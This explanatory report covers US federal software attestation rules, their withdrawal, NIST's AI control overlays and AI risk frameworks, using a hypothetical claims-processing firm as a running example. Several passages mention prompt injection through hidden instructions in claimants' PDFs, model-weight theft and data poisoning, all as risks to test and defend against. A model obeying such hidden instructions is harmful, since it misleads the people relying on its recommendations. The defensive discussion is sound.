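The rule covered software developed after 14 September 2022, older software that had a major new version after that date, and software that its producer updated continuously, such as a cloud service. It exempted agencies' own software, open-source software that an agency obtained freely and directly, and other free, publicly available programs. Young exempted free proprietary software, such as web browsers, because its users have no chance to negotiate with the producer. Free trials of a paid product still required an attestation form.

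Component makers were also exempt, because Young considered the producer of the finished product best placed to ensure its security. If the claims firm had sold its service to the Department of Veterans Affairs, it would have signed an attestation covering its own code and how it chose and tracked components, but the developer of its base model would not have had to sign one.

Companies could easily exploit these boundaries. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) reports a discussion among 18 practitioners from 17 companies. One described avoiding the form by never raising a product's major version number, and others seemed to know the trick already. In *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (Miller, Enck and colleagues, 2025), government officials said that some companies had published their source code to escape attestation. The officials were pleased because they could now read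 the code.

A supplier that could not attest to every practice could instead list the ones it lacked, describe how it limited the resulting risks and submit a plan of action with milestones. In the 2022 version, the agency could accept these documents and keep using the software on its own authority. From June 2023, the agency also had to ask OMB for an extension, and it had to stop using the software if it found the documents unsatisfactory or failed to make the request. OMB could also grant waivers, but only for a limited time and in exceptional circumstances.

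The government expected to use this procedure often. CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023), a notice asking for comments on the second draft, estimates that 16,688 suppliers would file forms and 14,105 would prepare plans of action. Officials thus assumed that about 85% of suppliers would fall short of what the form calls minimum requirements. If they were right, the rule in practice did less to block sales than to make suppliers write down their gaps and promise to close them, with OMB handling thousands of extension requests.

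### Three hours and twenty minutes

The Department of Homeland Security estimated that a supplier would need 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete the form for the first time. In the April 2023 notice in the Federal Register (2023), the department allowed three hours for a software quality analyst, at $67.90 an hour, and 20 minutes for a chief information security officer, at $177.66 an hour, for a total of about $263 per form. Officials took the three hours from an estimate for a form on telecommunications and video surveillance equipment, and acknowledged that the two forms were not quite alike. They also assumed that suppliers already had any extra documents an agency might request, including a software bill of materials.

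CISA estimated the government-wide cost to the public at $13.3 million. Almost half of the hours in that estimate were for plans of action, at six hours each. For the forms themselves, the notice's inputs give about 167,000 hours at three initial forms per supplier, which is twice the published total. CISA did not explain the difference in the notice.

Suppliers thought the estimate was absurdly low. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on Secure Software Development Attestation Common Form* (2023) describe work the estimate omits, such as validating compliance and getting agreement across the company before an executive signs. Six months later, in *Secure Software Self-Attestation Common Form* (2023), the Coalition asked CISA to imagine preparing the Secretary of Homeland Security to vouch for the same kind of information under oath, with every part of the department checking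 its share.

The Cybersecurity Coalition (2023), a group of security companies, argued that even a supplier with good practices might need new processes to assure the signatory that the statements were true. It conceded that the burden might decrease after the first round. In its comments on the second draft, the coalition estimated 200 to 1,000 hours per product (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *Coalition Submits Comments to CISA on Software Attestation Form*), or roughly $13,600 to $67,900 at the government's rate for an analyst. The claims firm, which has a single product, would need one employee to work on the form full time for between five weeks and half a year.

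Both groups represented companies that would have to sign the form, which gave them a reason to estimate high, but the gap is too wide for bias alone to explain. Neither side had timed the work, because no supplier had yet filed a form. The government counted the time to read the form, collect information and approve the submission, while the companies counted the time to find out whether the statements were true, which is most of the work for a firm with thousands of developers. Neither figure includes the cost of adopting a practice that the company lacked. A regulator needs all of these amounts to know what such a rule costs, but the government had only a borrowed guess at the smallest, the time to complete the form.

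CISA revised the first draft substantially after receiving 110 comments. It added "to the best of my knowledge", let the chief executive delegate the signature, and required notice only to agencies that had received the form. It also softened the requirement on the origin of code after the Cybersecurity Coalition pointed out that nobody could trace every contributor to an old open-source project. CISA left its estimate of 3 hours and 20 minutes unchanged.

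### Did signing make software safer?

Self-attestation is cheap for the government because a signature replaces an inspection. The hope is that an executive who could face prosecution will ask questions that nobody senior has asked before. Some practitioners in Lin and colleagues' discussion thought this had happened, and that the resulting change in company culture was worth more than any checklist. Others pointed out that the phrase "to the best of my knowledge" leaves room for interpretation. Another complaint was that attestation was good for the company but hard on the teams doing the work, because they had to answer yes or no. One participant had tried to document a build system that had been running for over 30 years.

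The threat of prosecution for a false statement also depends on somebody finding out that it is false. The 14 officials from ten agencies who attended Miller and colleagues' workshop in August 2024 thought the idea was sound but poorly executed. The SSDF had given them guidelines but no definite list to check. They wondered which agency had the resources to enforce the rule as the Internal Revenue Service enforces tax law. No agency did, and the softened wording would have made enforcement difficult anyway. A prosecutor who wanted to show that a company had not made a "good-faith effort" would have needed evidence of what its managers knew and did.

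*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2025 discussion in which another group of officials compared the problem to a clean kitchen that still produces dangerous food. The analogy is fair, but it applies to every standard based on conduct, and inspectors check restaurant kitchens because they can't test every meal. The form's more serious weakness was that software producers attested to their own compliance.

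These were small meetings of people who already cared about software security, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Better evidence doesn't seem to exist. There is no public count of the forms filed, and the government's data catalogue lists the central repository, the *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)*, as non-public. A count from the repository would also have been too low, because the Department of Transportation told suppliers not to submit their forms there, and some officials in Miller and colleagues' workshop said that agencies were collecting data but not uploading it.

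OMB had planned to start collecting figures by June 2024 on extensions, waivers and products that did not meet the requirements, but it does not appear to have published any. Those figures would have measured paperwork, an objection also raised in a commentary carried by Federal News Network. The commentary proposed judging the rule by how many agencies asked for specific data on the origin of software when they invited bids, rather than by the number of PDFs. Learning whether attestation improved security would have required comparing flaws or break-ins at companies that signed with those at similar companies that did not, and nobody seems to have tried this.

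### From expansion to withdrawal

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, President Biden tried to fix the system with Executive Order 14144, which would have replaced trust in a signature with machine-readable attestations that tracked where software came from. President Trump reversed this part in June 2025 with Executive Order 14306, leaving the ordinary form in force. The officials in Hamer and colleagues' discussion said the plan had not yet been fully thought out.

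The attestation requirement lasted seven more months. On 23 January 2026, OMB's new director, Vought (2026), rescinded both Biden-era memoranda in M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, which is less than two pages long. Vought called the old requirements "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also said they had diverted agencies from developing their own assurance requirements and had ignored insecure hardware.

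Vought was right to call the rule "unproven", but the government had not gathered the evidence needed to show whether it worked. "Burdensome" is harder to assess. The official estimate of $13.3 million is tiny for a market of nearly 17,000 suppliers, while the industry's figure would make the rule expensive, and Vought cited neither. The complaint about hardware is partly true, since the form covered firmware and products containing software but not the chips themselves. That would be a reason to add a hardware requirement. Agencies could already tailor requirements by adding their own conditions to the form or insisting on an outside assessment for critical software, though they may have lacked the staff to do so while trying to collect thousands of signatures.

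Most of the case for a stronger form was made before the government withdrew it. *Stakeholders call for CISA to align self-attestation efforts more closely with NIST* (Livesay, July 2024) reported on a proposal, published by the law and national security site Lawfare, that companies attest to every applicable NIST practice "without any added caveats". This would have given prosecutors a firmer basis for cases. It would also have moved the cost of an honest signature towards the industry's estimate, because an executive who can't plead ignorance has to investigate before signing. By then, CISA's supply chain lead, Shon Lyublanovits, had heard that the form left out things people wanted and had described the agency's approach as "crawl, walk, run", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA seeks feedback on final common form for secure software self-attestation* (2024). By that description,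 the government withdrew the form while the approach was still in its first stage.

There is also an argument for having a common form, even a weak one. *Software De-Simplified*, an account by the law firm Crowell, notes that the form was meant to standardise how the government evaluated its suppliers. Under the old rule, the claims firm could have written one company-wide attestation and sent copies to every agency. Now each agency may ask for something different, much as the firm's insurers do. Vought justified his memorandum partly by the burden on suppliers, but it will have increased that burden if many agencies write their own questionnaires. If most ask for nothing, suppliers will save money and the government will know less about the software it runs. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), written soon after the change, leaves open which will happen.

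The officials whom Hamer and colleagues met in 2025 had already bargained with vendors over software bills of materials without a clear mandate. Vendors sent partial lists or said they could not produce one, and argued that the government did not directly require them to. One official got results by relying on the size of their agency. Others had less leverage because they worked for smaller agencies or needed software with no real alternative. These officials would now have to negotiate over development practices too.

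An AI standard that rested only on an OMB memorandum could be withdrawn as easily as the software attestation was. One OMB director had imposed the attestation by memorandum, so another could remove it the same way, without a vote in Congress or a period for public comment. Young had expected the council that writes federal contracting rules to propose a regulation on the attestation form, which would have taken longer to write and to undo. After the withdrawal, suppliers that had spent heavily on compliance were in the same position as those that had waited.

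### What agencies can still ask of AI suppliers

Vought left agencies free to keep using the form. They may also write contracts that require a current software bill of materials on request, which for a cloud service should cover the software running in production. M-26-05 refers agencies to the SSDF and to CISA documents on software and hardware components for further guidance. Agencies must still keep a full inventory of their software and hardware and write assurance policies that fit their own risks.

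The old form has a practical advantage for agencies because it already has the OMB clearance that federal forms need under the law on paperwork burden. The version in *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024), from GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, shows clearance until 31 March 2027. Anything an agency adds needs separate clearance. The form also needs editing because it still describes completion as mandatory under two memoranda that no longer apply. Vought did not say what happens to forms already signed. By their terms they cover future versions of a product, so a supplier that has since dropped one of the practices would be wise to tell the agencies concerned.

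Neither the Biden-era memoranda nor the form mentions AI, but they applied to much AI software. A company that sold agencies access to a closed model had to attest like any other supplier, because it was providing a continuously updated cloud service. An open-weight model that an agency downloaded for free was exempt. M-26-05 removes the government-wide requirement for all suppliers and makes no separate provision for AI suppliers.

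The withdrawal mattered less for AI security than it might seem, because the signed statements concern secure environments, code and components. A developer might still have signed truthfully if all its engineers could copy the model weights, or if it had never checked its training data for poisoning. NIST's AI profile addresses both problems, but it came out four months after the form, and CISA's published form does not include the profile's new tasks.

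An agency that wants those protections can now write them into a contract, as the claims firm's insurers can. M-26-05 points to the SSDF "and associated appendices" without naming the AI profile, so the contract should cite the profile as SP 800-218A. It should also give the agency a right to see the evidence, because otherwise the agency would again have a signed statement it could not check.

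## NIST's security controls adapted to AI systems

Federal agencies check their own systems against NIST's catalogue of controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020). The catalogue covers hostile attacks, human error, natural disasters, structural failures, foreign intelligence services and privacy risks. NIST has been adapting it to AI since 2025, but as of December 2026 has published only a concept paper and an outline. The adapted catalogue could give the claims firm's customers a list of specific things that an outsider can check, which the attestation form lacked.

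### Families, baselines and tailoring

The catalogue has 1,196 entries in 20 families, according to SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-53 Rev 4 vs Rev 5*. Each family has a two-letter code, such as AC for access control, SI for system and information integrity, and SR for supply chain risk. An entry is either a control or an enhancement that strengthens one. SI-7, for example, is about detecting unauthorised changes, and its enhancement SI-7(5) adds an automatic response. A control has a requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in, and a discussion that explains the requirement without adding to it. AC-2, for instance, requires an organisation to review its user accounts but lets it decide how often.

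No organisation needs the whole catalogue. A companion document, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, lists the controls to start from for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, plus a set of privacy controls that applies at every level. An agency rates how much harm would follow if a system's information leaked, if someone altered that information, or if the system stopped working. The highest of the three ratings determines the list. If the claims firm sorted disability claims for the Department of Veterans Affairs, a day's outage might do limited harm, rated low, but a leak of medical files would do serious harm, rated moderate, so the moderate baseline would apply.

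The low baseline has 149 entries in myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, and the moderate baseline has nearly 290. Of the two, only the moderate baseline includes least privilege, the rule that people and programs get only the access they need, so an AI company could meet the whole low baseline and still let every engineer copy its model.

The agency then tailors the baseline by removing controls that don't apply, replacing any safeguard it can't use with another that does the same job, filling in the blanks in the controls' text, and adding detail where that text is too general. An overlay is tailoring that someone does once for many organisations. It can be a complete set of controls or a small set for one need, and any group can write one.

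### Why an assessor can check a control

NIST publishes a second companion, SP 800-53A, for assessors. It breaks each control into statements that are true or false about a particular system, and lists documents to examine, people to interview and mechanisms to test. The assessor marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". NIST's secure software practices for AI have no such companion and let companies omit tasks, so an assessor has no definite statements to mark. NIST is developing the overlays partly for this reason. In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) note that AI security guidelines are often very high-level and that people need guidelines they can assess consistently.

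The blanks can undo much of this advantage because each firm fills in its own values. If the claims firm decides to review its accounts every five years, and does so, it satisfies the control. An overlay can fix this by setting the same value for everyone, which also saves each firm from having to choose and defend its own. But overlays are voluntary too. NIST tells organisations they may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like, so a customer, an agency or a law would have to make the values binding.

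### Five use cases and one outline

NIST (2025) released the concept paper for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) on 14 August 2025. The paper proposed overlays for five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents working together, and AI developers. The first four are for organisations that use AI. The generative AI use case, for example, covers employees who use a language model to summarise documents or analyse data, whether the model runs on the organisation's own computers or a supplier's.

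The fifth use case is closest to a secure development standard. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it would map the catalogue's controls to the practices in SP 800-218A and to NIST's draft guidance on preventing misuse of models. A developer could then look up the controls for a task such as protecting model weights, along with their ready-made assessment procedures. NIST describes this mapping as "resources pending".

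In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of the first overlay, which covers using and fine-tuning predictive AI (systems that estimate outcomes or sort cases). NIST starts with the attacks in its taxonomy and finds catalogue controls that counter them. It then marks which controls an organisation should already have, and tailors the controls to two business scenarios. In the first, a model predicts when machines will fail. In the second, a model screens job applicants' CVs, and the organisation updates it after interviews and hires.

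The second scenario resembles the claims firm's business, since outsiders submit documents and some of them gain by fooling the model. The firm sorts those documents with a language model, so it would also need the generative overlay. If it later let the model send emails or make payments, it would need the agent overlay too. NIST intends organisations to combine overlays, though for a firm of forty people that could mean reading three documents to secure one product.

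None of the overlays exists as a full draft yet. NIST first planned to release one for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline set a new target of April to June 2026 for a volume on methods (IR 8605) and the predictive overlay (IR 8605A). On 5 May, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) listed both as still being drafted. In October NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on 20 October, lists only the concept paper and the outline, and no draft seems to have followed.

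The remaining volumes are 8605B on generative AI, 8605C for developers and 8605D, which combines the two use cases on agents. In January NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The developer volume is fourth in the order of release, so a legislature would have no text to cite in 2026. For the agent volume, NIST can draw on more than 500 responses to a request for information on agent security from its centre for testing advanced AI.

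The overlays also depend on a taxonomy that is changing. Each worked example in the outline cites attacks by their codes in the 2025 edition. That edition has a draft successor, SP 2400-102, so NIST may have to redo part of the mapping to match it before publishing the first overlay.

### Three controls at the claims firm

The outline gives worked examples for 11 controls and enhancements and lists 48 more that could be included. The table shows one of the worked examples, on access, and two of the 48, on integrity and supply chain provenance. The last column applies NIST's usual assessment methods to the claims firm.

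| Control | General requirement, in brief | AI adjustment in the outline | What an assessor would look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Give users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their tasks. | Applies this to services, models, training pipelines and AI agents. Organisations should consider giving each pipeline its own identity and limiting it to specific datasets, models and computers. | A list of every person and program that can read the weights, with reasons; a test in which the training account tries to open files it doesn't need |
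| SI-7, software, firmware and information integrity | Use tools to detect unauthorised changes to the items the organisation names, and respond as it has specified. | None yet | Weights and training sets on the list of items; records of hash checks; an alert after the assessor changes a test copy |
| SR-4, provenance | Document, monitor and maintain the provenance of the systems, components and data the organisation names. | None yet | A register showing the source and version of the base model and each dataset; one item that the assessor can trace back to its source |

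AC-6 is fairly straightforward to assess, because a test login will show whether an engineer can copy the weights. The outline adds something useful here, since a company might review its employees' access every month but overlook the training software, which can read everything.

SI-7 and SR-4 each contain a blank for the organisation to fill in, and they apply only to the items it names there. If the claims firm lists its application code but not its weights, it can satisfy SI-7 without checking whether someone has altered the model. NIST could fix this by filling in the blank itself with "model weights, training data and pipeline code". This would cost developers little, since computing and comparing hashes takes little compute.

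Provenance is harder to adapt because NIST's practices for AI let the claims firm list the origin of its base model's training data as "unknown", while SR-4 gives the firm a reason not to mention that data. SR-4 has a blank for naming the systems and data it covers. If the firm named the training data there, an assessor would have reason to mark it down for the unknown origin, so a cautious firm would leave the data out. A good overlay would require the firm to list the data but would accept a documented "unknown", because a buyer needs to know about the gap. SR-4 is also missing from all three baselines, so even an agency with a high-impact system may have no process for it.

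In all 11 worked examples, NIST adds to the discussion, the part of a control that creates no requirements. It never changes the requirement itself, and it fills in a blank in only one example, RA-5, which covers vulnerability scanning. Organisations would scan when they deploy a system, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals they define. An assessor could check the first two, but the organisation decides the third. As the outline stands, an assessor could fail the claims firm on the general text of the catalogue but hardly ever on the parts about AI. NIST uses the examples to illustrate the level of detail it has in mind, and the draft may be stricter. If it isn't, the overlay will be a weak basis for an audit, though still a good guide for engineers.

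Two of the examples also need changes to suit developers of language models. For SI-3(8), on unauthorised commands, NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as programs detect SQL injection. That would catch a system command in a claimant's PDF, but not a hidden plain-English instruction to recommend payment. For SC-7(10), on data theft, the outline covers deployment and maintenance but not training, on the assumption that ordinary IT methods may prevent theft during development. That may be reasonable for a company that predicts machine failures, but a developer of a closed model has as much to lose from theft on the last day of training as on the day of release, so the developer volume can't adopt the same assumption.

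At its January workshop, NIST also asked whether AI brings risks that the catalogue does not address well, and whether to deal with them in the overlays, in the catalogue or in separate documents (NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) has the full list of questions). The catalogue's last update, in August 2025, added three entries, on log format, resilient design and finding the root causes of flaws. None is specific to AI, and NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* confirms that the baselines did not change.

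### Do overlays save effort?

NIST's main argument about cost is that organisations "don't have to start from scratch", as NIST (2025) wrote when announcing a webinar on the project. Pillitteri and Vassilev, who led the webinar, argued that AI systems need largely the same controls as other software, and that many organisations know NIST's control catalogue and may already be using it.

In one example, Pillitteri and Vassilev list 11 controls and enhancements against model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the model itself. The moderate baseline already contains ten of them, all but SC-32, which covers dividing a system into separate parts. A federal agency with that baseline would mostly have to extend existing safeguards to its model weights and training pipelines. It would already have the staff, the software and an assessor who knows the method. The extension still takes work,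 since an agency that logs access to its payroll database may not log access to a folder of model files. Pillitteri and Vassilev account for this with a gap analysis, in which the organisation checks which parts of the AI system its controls cover.

The January outline is less encouraging, because only five of its 11 worked examples are in the moderate baseline. The other six include modelling threats during development and preventing data theft, so an agency that fully complied with the baseline would still have new work to do. The longer list could add much more work. At the workshop, NIST asked whether the list was too inclusive and whether there was a "magic number" of controls beyond which people would stop using the overlay.

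Some entries reflect the catalogue's origin as a tool for federal systems. PT-6 covers the public notices that agencies must issue under the Privacy Act when they keep certain records about people. A private company has no such duty for its own records. PE-9(2) covers automatic voltage controls for critical equipment, which a firm that rents its servers doesn't manage. SA-17(3) requires developers to prove formally, as far as feasible, that a system's specification is consistent with its security policy. Engineers do this for a few very critical systems, but hardly anyone could afford it for software that screens CVs. NIST will presumably drop or narrow some of these entries during tailoring. If it doesn't, each user will have to explain why they don't apply, and the explanations will take time to write and check.

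### Starting with none of the controls

A start-up is in a different position, because NIST builds each overlay on top of controls that the start-up doesn't have. The method assumes a company-wide security programme with an explicit risk tolerance, general controls already in place, and a process for assessing and monitoring them. By May 2026 NIST had added familiarity with its risk management process and control catalogue to these assumptions. The outline also assumes the whole moderate baseline, and may even include an enhancement without the control it strengthens. For example, it includes SC-7(10) but not SC-7, the basic control on monitoring and restricting traffic at a network's edge, so a start-up that followed only the overlay would be enhancing a control it hadn't put in place.

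Suppose the claims firm's cloud provider takes care of 90 of the moderate baseline's 290 or so entries, and each of the other 200 takes two working days to set up and document (the 90 and the two days are invented). The firm would need 400 working days, nearly two years for one person, to reach the point where NIST's method starts. At the same rate, the outline's 59 entries would take at most another 118 days, and fewer because some are already in the baseline. A company that has long sold to the government has already done the baseline work and would need only those additional days. The overlay therefore saves work mainly for such companies and could give them an advantage over new competitors.

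Start-ups usually have some security controls already. A firm that sells to insurers probably has passwords, backups and logs, and perhaps a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines controls that the company has largely chosen itself. Much of this overlaps with NIST's catalogue, though someone still has to match the two control by control. A start-up can also use the low baseline and add least privilege and a few other controls to protect its model weights.

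NIST seems aware of the problem, since it asked reviewers for alternatives to the moderate-baseline assumption and promised to revisit it. NIST could instead print, at the front of each overlay, the general controls that the AI-specific ones depend on. For the claims firm, these might be 30 or 40 entries on accounts, logs, network boundaries, backups and patches. NIST has cut down the moderate baseline before, to make SP 800-171, its list for contractors. A short list would give less assurance than the full baseline, but the firm might actually carry it out.

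### Machine-readable evidence

Much of the cost of controls comes from proving that they are in place. The claims firm may describe the same access rules in a security plan, an assessor's spreadsheet and ten insurers' questionnaires, and then update all of them when it changes cloud provider. To reduce this copying, NIST developed the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a set of standard file formats for catalogues, baselines, security plans, assessment results and lists of unfixed problems. Each control has a fixed identifier, so a program can match the firm's statement about AC-6 with the requirement, the overlay's values and the latest test result.

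The saving could be large for AI because models change often. If the firm retunes its model every three weeks, it must account for about 17 versions a year. A script could compare each version's hash with the register, try to open the weights from an account that shouldn't have access, and write the results to an OSCAL file. An insurer's software could read the file and flag only what had changed. The same file would serve all ten insurers if they accepted it in place of their own questionnaires.

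A small firm has to buy or write software to produce security documents in OSCAL, which is worthwhile only if enough customers want them. Outside government, that condition is the main obstacle. OMB tried to create demand among federal agencies in July 2024 by giving them two years to obtain tools that can read and produce cloud security documents in OSCAL or a successor format. NIST could help by publishing each overlay in OSCAL along with the text, so that firms could load the controls directly instead of retyping them. In the outline, NIST promises the final overlays in "different data formats" but does not name any. According to Pillitteri, the formats already available for the main catalogue make the controls easier to implement (NIST, 2025).

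Automation works best for controls a computer can test, such as who can read a file or whether a hash matches. It helps little with a threat model or a manager's decision to accept a risk, which one person still has to write and another has to judge. A vague statement such as "access is restricted as appropriate" remains vague in a machine-readable file. OSCAL would therefore save the most on an overlay whose blanks are filled with specific values, but the January outline gives very few.

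## NIST's risk management frameworks for AI

Two of NIST's frameworks are much less prescriptive than its control catalogue. The AI Risk Management Framework covers the harm an AI system might do to people, organisations and society. The Cybersecurity Framework covers attacks on all kinds of computer systems. Both list outcomes and let each organisation decide how to achieve them. Legislators like to cite them because they are short, free and widely known. But developers have to decide how much is enough, which is awkward when a law attaches consequences to that decision.

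### Govern, map, measure and manage

NIST released the AI framework on 26 January 2023, after workshops and several public drafts, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework lists "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, along with others such as safety, privacy and fairness.

The framework has 72 outcomes under four functions. "Govern" covers who is responsible and how much risk the organisation will accept. At the claims firm, the managing director might make one engineer responsible for the model's security and bar the model from approving payments. Under "map", the firm describes the system and the people it affects, and notes that claimants upload PDFs and some have a reason to cheat. Under "measure", it tests whether hidden text in a PDF changes the model's recommendation. Under "manage", it uses the results to decide whether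 to fix the weakness, accept it or switch the feature off. Governing continues throughout the other three functions, and NIST expects organisations to move back and forth between those three.

An online Playbook suggests ways to achieve each outcome. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which describes 12 risks and proposes just over 200 actions. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

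The framework is also changing. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*. These topics have little to do with theft or tampering. On 9 December 2026, NIST released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The draft retains the four functions, so a developer that has organized its records by function can probably leave them that way.

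The draft imposes no new duties on developers, and version 1.0 is still the finished version. Insurers whose contracts cite "the NIST AI framework" should now specify the version.

### The Cybersecurity Framework and its AI profile

NIST wrote the first version of its older Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids, and many other companies adopted it. Version 2.0, from February 2024, has 106 outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A company records its current and target positions on each outcome, then works to close the gap.

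NIST added the "govern" function in version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework to get senior managers involved. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guideline, recommends that the parts of a large organisation keep registers of their technology risks and pass them to the people who manage risk for the whole enterprise. A forty-person firm could use a single spreadsheet instead, as long as its managing director reads it.

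Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, adapt the framework to AI. NIST published this preliminary draft, IR 8596, on 16 December 2025. It has three focus areas:

- **Secure:** protecting AI systems, including their models, data and supply chains.
- **Defend:** using AI to improve an organisation's own cyber defences.
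- **Thwart:** withstanding attackers who use AI.

Developers will find most of what they need under "secure". The other two areas apply to them mainly as they would to any company with a network to defend. The claims firm, for example, might use an AI tool to sort security alerts and should expect more convincing phishing emails.

The draft adds notes on AI to the general framework's outcomes and proposes a priority (high, moderate or foundational) for each outcome in each focus area. An outcome can have a higher priority for protecting a model than for resisting AI-written phishing. This is more precise than a single rating, but 106 outcomes across three areas could produce about 300 ratings, and a small firm would want to read only a third of them. "Foundational" is also an odd name for the lowest priority, because it suggests work that should come first.

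NIST may remove the ratings, as it did in a similar profile for semiconductor manufacturing. In the second draft of that profile, released on 2 December 2026 after comments from the industry, NIST (2026) dropped the tables that rated how critical each outcome was. It also stressed that the profile is voluntary and not a regulation. Companies may worry that a customer or regulator will treat a suggested priority as a minimum. But without ratings, a firm with limited time has to rank the outcomes itself, and the claims firm has no specialist to do that.

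Comments on the AI profile closed on 30 January 2026. NIST planned to use them for the next stage, an "initial public draft", but that draft does not seem to have appeared. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which runs the project, held online working sessions in the spring and has since changed the name, as NCCoE's *Cyber SI Profile* shows. After a year, developers have a preliminary draft that is useful as a reading list but poorly suited to citing in a contract.

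### From an outcome to an action

Under MEASURE 2.7, the AI framework's item on security testing, an organisation should evaluate and document the security and resilience of its AI system, as identified under "map". If the claims firm never listed prompt injection among its risks under "map", it could argue that it had nothing to evaluate.

Suppose the firm did list it. The Playbook suggests red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers, and measures such as how long it takes to get around a defence. It sets no pass mark, and the framework leaves the acceptable level of risk to each organisation. An engineer might write fifty fake claims containing hidden instructions to recommend payment, and test every retuned model on them. The managing director might decide to hold back any version that follows the hidden instructions in more than one of the fifty, and to have a person approve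 payments, since some attack will eventually work. This is a sensible plan, but the firm itself chose the number of test claims, the pass mark and the schedule. Another firm could allow ten successful attacks, test once a year and cite the same outcome.

The Cybersecurity Framework's PR.DS-01 looks more definite. It calls for an organisation to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of stored data, which for the claims firm should include the tuned weights as well as the claims files. The firm could encrypt the weights, record a hash of each version and keep a backup somewhere else. It would still have to decide who holds the decryption key, which largely determines whether an employee can steal the model. Encrypted storage also does little to protect a model in use, because its weights normally sit unencrypted in the server's memory. PR.DS-10 covers data in use.

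| Outcome | Least effort that arguably fits | A thorough version |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.7: evaluate and document security | An engineer tries some hostile prompts for an afternoon and writes a page of notes | Automated attacks on every version, an outside red team each year, and written limits for stopping a release |
| PR.DS-01: protect stored data | The cloud provider's standard encryption, with ten employees able to download the weights | Separate keys for the weights, no direct downloads, hash checks and rehearsed recovery from backup |

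The first column might take the firm a day and the second could take months. Neither framework has a rule for choosing between the columns, though under both the choice should depend on the firm's risks.

NIST narrows the gap with "informative references", which link an outcome to more detailed texts. NIST's *Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026) announced a guide to these references in August, with two sample use cases and examples of using AI tools with them. A developer can follow a link from PR.DS-01 to SC-28, the control catalogue's entry on protecting stored information. SC-28 is more specific, but the developer still has to fill in blanks, including which information the control covers. NIST's planned overlays could fill in some of these blanks.

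A private mapping, Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2025), similarly matches the AI framework with a general list of controls. Under the first "govern" outcome, an organisation's policies and practices on AI risk should be "in place, transparent, and implemented effectively". The mapping connects this to a control on establishing and circulating security documentation, and labels the relationship "intersects with", meaning that the two only partly overlap. The label is accurate because a firm could satisfy that control with a well-written policy that its engineers ignore. Whether policies are "implemented effectively" is harder to check than whether they are in place and transparent.

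In *Thoughts on NIST's Draft Cybersecurity Framework Profile for AI*, Stanley wanted NIST to deal with this in the Cyber AI Profile itself. He called the draft a useful step towards a shared language and proposed adding common ways of deploying generative AI, defined kinds of evidence, and documents for procurement. The evidence would probably be the most useful addition for the claims firm. NIST could say, for example, that a test report should give the model version, the attacks tried and how many worked. The firm could still choose its own tests, but a customer could see at once if it had chosen easy ones.

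### The bill for federal agencies

Members of Congress have tried for several years to make federal agencies use the AI framework. The latest attempt is H.R. 8819, which Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) introduced in May 2026 with Zach Nunn (R-Iowa) and Don Beyer (D-Va.). FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST’s AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill* reports that the bill went to the House science committee. Beyer called it "a natural starting point".

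In the text dated 3 March 2026, the operative sections of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026) direct NIST to write new standards and guidelines, "including minimum requirements", for AI that agencies or their contractors operate. The bill's long title, like the usual description of it, mentions only a duty to use the framework. NIST would keep the new standards consistent with the framework as far as practicable, follow the government's preference for consensus standards, and write them so that someone can assess conformity. When NIST's director considered a standard ready for widespread adoption, it would go to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue it under the same law as the mandatory federal standards for information security.

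This plan is better than the title suggests, because minimum requirements would give an assessor something to check. An agency told only to "use" 72 outcomes could largely decide for itself whether it had done so. Lieu had co-led a House task force on AI, whose 2024 report said that the framework "only sets the theoretical baseline" and "is not a standards document".

The bill's weakness is that it gives NIST no deadline for the main standards and leaves the director to judge when they are ready. NIST would also study gaps in existing standards for testing the AI that agencies buy, but only if Congress provided the money. The bill's only firm deadline is for a report 90 days after that study. Given how far behind schedule NIST's control overlays have fallen, agencies could wait years for anything binding.

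The scope is wide, although national security systems are exempt. "AI system" includes any software that runs even partly on AI. If the claims firm sorted disability claims for the Department of Veterans Affairs, the minimum requirements could apply to its whole application. The developer of the firm's open-weight base model would have no direct duty, since it doesn't operate anything for the agency.

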